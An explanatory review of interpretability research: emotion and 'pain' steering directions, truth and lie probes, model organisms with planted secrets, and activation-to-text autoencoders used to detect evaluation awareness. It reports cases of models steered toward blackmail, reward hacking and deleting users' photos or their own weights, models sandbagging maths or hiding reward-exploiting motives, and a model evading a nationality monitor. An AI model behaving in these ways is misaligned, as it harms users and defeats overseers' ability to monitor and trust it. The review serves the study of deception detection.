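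Harm aimed at the model scored 0.43 and the user's suffering scored −0.60. The first was higher in all 25 models. The difference was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 in four static embeddings. Changing insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot" lowered the pain score by about 0.45, much more than it lowered the scores for fear or negative emotion, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap either.

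This is good evidence that the direction depends on who the target is, but "pain" is an awkward name for it. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, those about a user's physical pain (such as a migraine or a broken arm) scored lowest, below even casual chat.

The direction may track harm to whoever speaks next rather than to the model itself, though the researchers don't consider this settled. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, and read the activations just before the user's reply, harm still scored 0.46. It scored about the same when they told the model it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker, according to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026).

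### What averaged word vectors cannot test

The static baseline, which averages word vectors, can't explain some of the evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Changing "two" to "twenty" should make "The child has been missing for two hours" more alarming, but not "The shop has been open for two hours". Both sentences have eight words, so the change shifts their averages by the same amount in the same direction. The baseline therefore can't represent the difference in alarm, though a network that processes context can.

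The baseline also can't reproduce steering results, because a list of word vectors produces no behaviour to change. According to van der Ben and colleagues' summary of the original results, steering Claude's emotion directions changed its preferences and made it more likely to attempt blackmail and to reward hack, which means cheating to get a good score. *Breaking Bad* (2026) gives figures for a related direction, which represents a task going badly. On one task, a model cheated 41% of the time without steering, 75% with some steering and 87% with more.

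These effects show that the directions can influence behaviour, though they may do so by making some words more likely. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) proposes this kind of explanation for why steering valence and arousal changes how often models refuse requests or flatter users.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran the most detailed steering tests. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to stop answering that an AI has no feelings. They then had the models choose between two described buttons while adding the pain direction to the activations. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the destructive button.

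| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The effect is large, and steering with random directions or the fear direction doesn't reproduce it. The model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the effect isn't due to general damage. But when asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices don't look like a preference for harm.

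They don't look like attempts to escape pain either. Steering reduced how often the model pressed a button that promised free relief from 86% to 56%. The models did press a relief button again more often when it secretly did nothing, which resembles relief-seeking, but in the 32-billion-parameter model random directions had almost as large an effect. The difference between the fake button and the working one was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with random directions.

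An animal in pain often tries to make it stop, so this result could count against the name. Tagliabue and colleagues also suggest that the direction resembles inescapable pain, which can make animals stop trying to escape. That is possible, but then seeking relief and failing to seek it could both count as signs of pain. In Othello, the rules determine which moves should become legal after an edit to the board, so the edit can clearly fail. No comparable rule determines how a language model in pain should behave.

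The steering experiments also don't show that the direction matters at its ordinary strength. Without steering, the model never chose the destructive button in 560 choices across 140 conversations where users mistreated it. Removing the direction had no visible effect in 24 of 25 cases, although this is weak evidence because the models showed no distress to reduce. The steering effect also depends on a narrow range of strengths. At half the steering strength, most choices were close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

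Asking the model doesn't supply the missing record. The 32-billion-parameter model gave denials to all eight test questions about its own state before fine-tuning and to none afterwards, so its answers depend on its training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested self-reports more directly by adding the pain direction and asking models what had changed, and found that they do not report it.

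## Applying a checked method to concepts with no independent record

Nobody can look up whether a language model believed its last answer or suspected that somebody was testing it. These are unlabelled concepts, meaning that no independent record gives their value in the model on a given input. They are also among the concepts that AI safety researchers most want to measure. The argument for trusting an interpretability method on them has three steps:

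1. The method recovered structure that researchers already knew, such as the order of the months.
2. The new concept resembles the known one in the ways that matter to the method.
3. Researchers can therefore trust the method's output on the new concept.

Checks against maps, calendars and board games provide evidence only about the first step, and that evidence is weaker if a bad method could easily have passed.

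### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a researcher gives even odds that a method is sound, meaning that it reports structure the model really has. A sound method passes the check 95% of the time. An unsound method, which might owe its score to the probe's labels or to word associations, passes 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds to

P(sound | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

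The researcher has learned almost nothing. Requiring the method to also beat a baseline such as static word embeddings might cut an unsound method's pass rate to 20% without changing a sound method's. A pass would then raise the researcher's confidence that the method is sound to 0.95/1.15, or about 83%.

| Pass rate of unsound methods | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
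| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

The last column assumes that the model has the structure and that the researcher described it in the model's terms. Linear probes failed when Othello squares were labelled "black" and "white" but succeeded when they were labelled "mine" and "yours", so the first result was no reason to give up on linear probes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the structure is missing or misdescribed, and that a sound method then fails as often as an unsound one. In the bottom row, a sound method would fail 35% of the time (0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 80%), and a failure would lower confidence in the method only to 30%.

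These numbers are invented, but *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) reports similar rates measured on T5, a family of small language models. Cao and Wang assembled 7 cases in which they knew the model used a particular representation to produce its output, and 34 in which they knew it didn't. The last column of the table converts their error counts into a confidence, starting from even odds.

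| Rule for concluding that the model uses a representation | False conclusions in 34 cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read it | 13 | 72% |
| An intervention on it changes the output | 7 | 83% |
| The full protocol | 1 | 97% |

The full protocol copies the representation between matched sentences in which, for example, two people swap roles. It also removes and restores the representation, and compares each effect with the strongest control. It rejects interventions that push activations outside their normal range. The protocol gave no verdict in 6 of the 41 cases. All three rules identified the 7 positive cases, but 7 cases are too few to establish a detection rate.

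Cao and Wang searched for geometric structure spread across T5's activations, and none of their 36 candidates passed. But all three detectors also failed some tests on trained models known to contain their targets, although one succeeded on models engineered to contain its target. They therefore conclude only that these 36 candidates failed, not that T5 has no such structure. The same caution applies when a lie detector finds no lies, if nobody has shown that it can detect known lies.

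Even 97% confidence in a method applies only to the kind of case tested. Suppose a method that is sound on the calendar has a 60% chance of being sound on deception, and a method that is unsound on the calendar has no chance. Then 83% confidence that a method is sound on the calendar gives 0.83 × 0.6, or about 50%, confidence that it is sound on deception.

### How the new concept may differ

| Concept | Does text name it? | Is its shape known? | What do the labels describe? | Is there a reason to conceal it? |
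|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Usually | Yes, a cycle | The month in the text | No |
| Discs in Othello | Never | Yes, 64 squares | The board | No |
| Truth of a statement | Rarely | No | The world | Sometimes |
| Lying | Rarely | No | Usually the instructions to the model | Yes, if training penalizes detected lies |
| Awareness of being tested | Rarely | No | Whether the text is a test | Yes, if test results affect training or release |

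A method can identify months from the words for them, but people who lie rarely say so in the text. Researchers therefore have to create examples of lying, and a probe may detect anything else those examples have in common. A model can still represent something that its text doesn't state. Othello-GPT, for example, represents the discs on the board, although its move lists don't include them. But Othello-GPT needs the discs to predict legal moves, while a model may not need a general representation of deception to deceive.

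*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a chess program to show how that could happen. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, and an opponent can learn to expect them. But the search may produce each one separately, with nothing in the program that corresponds to the idea of a discovered attack. If a model's lies arose this way, a probe would have no common pattern to find.

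Labels are a more immediate problem. A label for a lie is supposed to describe the model, but researchers usually base it on the prompt. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and tone of voice. The benchmark containing this prompt would count the reply as dishonest, though the model may just have been writing fiction.

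When told that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning, so it may have believed what it said. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous virus, as the dataset's designers intended, but then said that it had done so deliberately. A detector that disagreed with the official label in any of these cases might be right.

The last difference is that training may lead a model to conceal some concepts, but it gives the model no reason to hide the order of the months. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications under a reward that favoured some nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. The researchers suspect that this was a reflex rather than a plan to deceive the monitor. If so, training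 can hide information without the model intending it. Training against a probe might hide information from the probe in the same way, and checking a method on maps or calendars doesn't test for this.

### Probes for truth

Truth is an intermediate case, because researchers can check whether a statement is true but not whether the model treats it as true. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computed the difference in activations within pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", then took the main direction of these differences. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts.

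A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 at distinguishing true from false on new affirmative statements, but only 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time. A direction that tracked how well "Sun" and "star" go together would do the same, because the words also go together in the false statement "The Sun is not a star." The model isn't limited to such associations, since a direction fitted to both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones. But a researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have seen an excellent held-out score and missed the problem.

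The AUC also varied with the subject matter. It fell to 0.792 on a set of more obscure facts, only about a third of which the model could complete correctly. On a mixture of two datasets, it was 0.638, while an ordinary probe that could combine several directions reached 0.841. There may be no single truth direction that works across all kinds of facts.

Punctuation affected the result. A full stop gives both sentences the same last token, but without it the last token is "star" or "planet", and the difference between the activations partly reflects those two words. Omitting the full stop nearly eliminated the ordinary probe's advantage, which would have made truth look like a single direction.

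### Probes for lies

*Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on honest and false answers about history and then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in geography and science. The probe may have learned to recognize a feature of the prompts instead of lying, as the paper acknowledges. Every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Testing the probe on new subjects doesn't rule this out, because all three subjects used the same prompt templates.

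*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier probes had learned to detect negation, text probability, scenarios about deception, or writing style. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In the hardest part of Liars' Bench, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows. The benchmark's own probe had an AUC of 0.12 there on Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

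Al Zami and colleagues computed a direction without using labelled lies. They had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted its average activations for the honest characters from its average activations for the deceptive ones. Adding characters who pretend not to know things improved the results on the hardest part. But a rule that only checks whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the activations, already had an AUC of 0.916 on that part.

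To control for wording, they compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, these were 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Their three main role-play directions did no better than random directions on these replies, on either Llama or Qwen, so the improvement had come from the wording of the denials.

The researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after both kinds, so a denial was a lie after the first kind and honest after the second. This is the best control in any of these studies of lying, because a simpler explanation would rely on the text of the denials, which is the same in both cases. The difference in activations also gave a more promising direction, which separated lies from identical honest denials on two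 models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

Even this direction might not measure knowledge. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so differences in topic or form might explain part of the result. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at a strict threshold, which wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Each detector caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

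### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can create a record by training a model to have a particular trait, such as a hidden goal, and then test whether a method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 model organisms at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

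They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
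| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUC fell much less than its accuracy. It still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but the threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations, no longer separates them. Thresholds can cause errors elsewhere too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

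Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers gave ordinary models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the first and third detectors were already near chance, so they can't detect this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training caused its decline.

Either way, these results are evidence against assuming that a method that works on one concept will work on another. The detectors worked on one kind of lie and mostly failed on another, even though two kinds of lie have much more in common than lies and months do.

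A model organism helps only if it has the intended trait. A model trained to deny something might have learned to deny it by reflex, or come to believe the denial. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. They tested their own model organisms on tasks that depend indirectly on the belief, such as translating "I went" into French, which requires *allée* for a woman and *allé* for a man. On these tasks, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as if they held the planted belief about gender 78% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time.

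The main check on belief was circular, as the researchers point out. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief. A separate language model that read this reasoning then detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the selection had favoured this detector. If researchers can verify a lie only by detecting it another way, their test cases cannot include lies that no method can detect.

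### Activations translated into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that needs neither labels nor a proposed shape. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first receives the activations **h** for one token and writes a short description. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate **ĥ** of the activations. Training minimizes the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖². The estimates account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

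Training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the estimates only slightly worse. In their tests on five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though accuracy on one task rose only from 83% to 86%.

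The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. All of these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. The researchers note that the checks don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's own thinking.

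The main application is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They say they can't validate these readings against ground truth because the model's belief is unobservable. Instead, they made three changes that should affect whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested and checked whether the readings changed accordingly.

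- **Tests and real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised the readings on all six evaluations tried, and pushing them the other way lowered them.
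- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts to look more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried, although several of the differences were within noise.

The readings track something about tests, but it may not be a belief that the model is being tested. One flagged description called the text "consistent with swebench task format", a well-known coding benchmark. A model can recognize the style of a benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it, and rewriting the prompt removes that style. The steering direction came from comparing a prompt that mentions testing with one that doesn't, so it may add the topic of testing rather than the suspicion of being tested. Giving another language model only the text and asking whether it looks like a test would be a useful baseline.

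The researchers acknowledge that the size of the readings means little. If the descriptions wrongly mention a test for one token in 1,000, checking 50 tokens flags about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). At a rate of one token in 100, it flags about 39%.

In one evaluation, the model's own words provide a partial record. The scenario gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, and the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. It stated this suspicion in more responses than the readings flagged. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but the descriptions showed no sign of awareness even for tokens right next to the statement. For users of the method, this is the most worrying of the results on evaluation awareness.

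The method did better on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent given the descriptions could discover this without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, the researchers chose which layer to describe partly because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the individual flaws but not the hidden motive. An auditor who didn't know the answer might have chosen that layer and missed the motive.

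### Interventions and predictions

When a concept has no independent record, an intervention can still test a reading if the reading implies a specific change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the descriptions of its activations to describe a penalty for even numbers, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a change in a random direction.

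This is good evidence that the activations contained information about the reward and that the model used it. The edit replaced only the word for "reward", so it didn't directly promote odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Deception is harder to test this way, because it doesn't imply one particular answer.

Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causality and interpretability, explain more generally why such evidence may not be enough. A claim is identifiable only if the evidence rules out the alternatives. If the positive texts in a dataset are always about films and the negative ones always about politics, a method can recover the combination of sentiment and topic, but more data of the same kind will not separate the two. The lies and the fiction game in *Rift* have the same problem. The remedy is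 data in which one factor changes without the other, like the identical denials that Al Zami and colleagues used.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish an average effect from an explanation of a single case. An experiment may show that changing some activations makes lies less common across a set of prompts, but that doesn't establish that a particular answer would have been honest if those activations had been different. They consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled data, yet explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires such a claim.

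Researchers can also predict behaviour without changing any activations. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as something that helps predict what a system will do. They compare a model to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can vary a prompt in a similar way to test whether a model's false statements depend on what the user is likely to believe.

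Such tests are also limited because several beliefs may predict the same behaviour, and a model keeping up a lie will give follow-up answers consistent with it. Agents that write code or use other tools may be easier to study because their actions can contradict their statements.

### Describing a representation before naming it

Most of these difficulties begin when someone gives a direction a name such as "deception". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes postponing the name. Before asking whether any human concept fits a pattern, researchers would show that they can find it repeatedly, describe when it occurs, and change the model's behaviour by intervening on it. Pierucci and colleagues are especially interested in patterns that no human concept describes well.

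They argue that interpretability keeps finding familiar concepts partly because researchers look for them. Probes need labels, and researchers usually judge even methods that don't need labels by whether people can name the results. Engels and colleagues, for example, found the calendar rings by looking through hundreds of plots and picking out the shapes they recognized.

This research programme has no results so far. The paper's mathematical argument is that an idealized network has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't show that any trained model uses a property that people can't describe. Waiting to name the pain direction would have helped, because its effects are much better established than its meaning. But waiting can't fully replace interpretation. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a pattern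 is dangerous, and a list of its effects in past experiments may not cover the situation that matters.

### Whether success carries over

Some researchers expect methods to transfer from simple cases to complex ones. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* proposes testing methods on colour before attempting concepts such as deception. In its experiment, a small network learned to compress red, green and blue values into four numbers while training pulled red towards a chosen position. Although pure red carried the label "red" only half the time, the colours formed a wheel with red at the chosen position. The paper explicitly assumes that the "core mechanisms of embedding and representation remain similar" in much more complex domains, but concedes that colour may be unusually easy and that labelling deception is more subjective.

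Testing techniques on colour first is useful mainly for ruling some out. The network has to represent colour to do its task, and the researchers know every input exactly, so a technique that fails on colour is unlikely to work on deception. Success is weaker evidence, because many techniques could pass this test.

Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, but they don't claim that transfer will fail. They note that steering directions taken from a single pair of prompts can work reasonably well in other contexts. They object that nobody has the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test transfer. Without such examples, a detector's output is weak grounds for an expensive decision such as pausing a deployment.

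How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that detectors will be one of several auditing tools, but think they are far from being able to support claims such as being 95% sure that a model lacks a certain goal.

The translated activations have already been useful in the weaker sense of suggesting what to check. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then looked for and found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. The descriptions didn't have to be reliable, because the researchers could check the training data. When a method indicates that a model has no hidden goal, researchers have no comparable record to check, so they would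 need to know beforehand how often the method is wrong.
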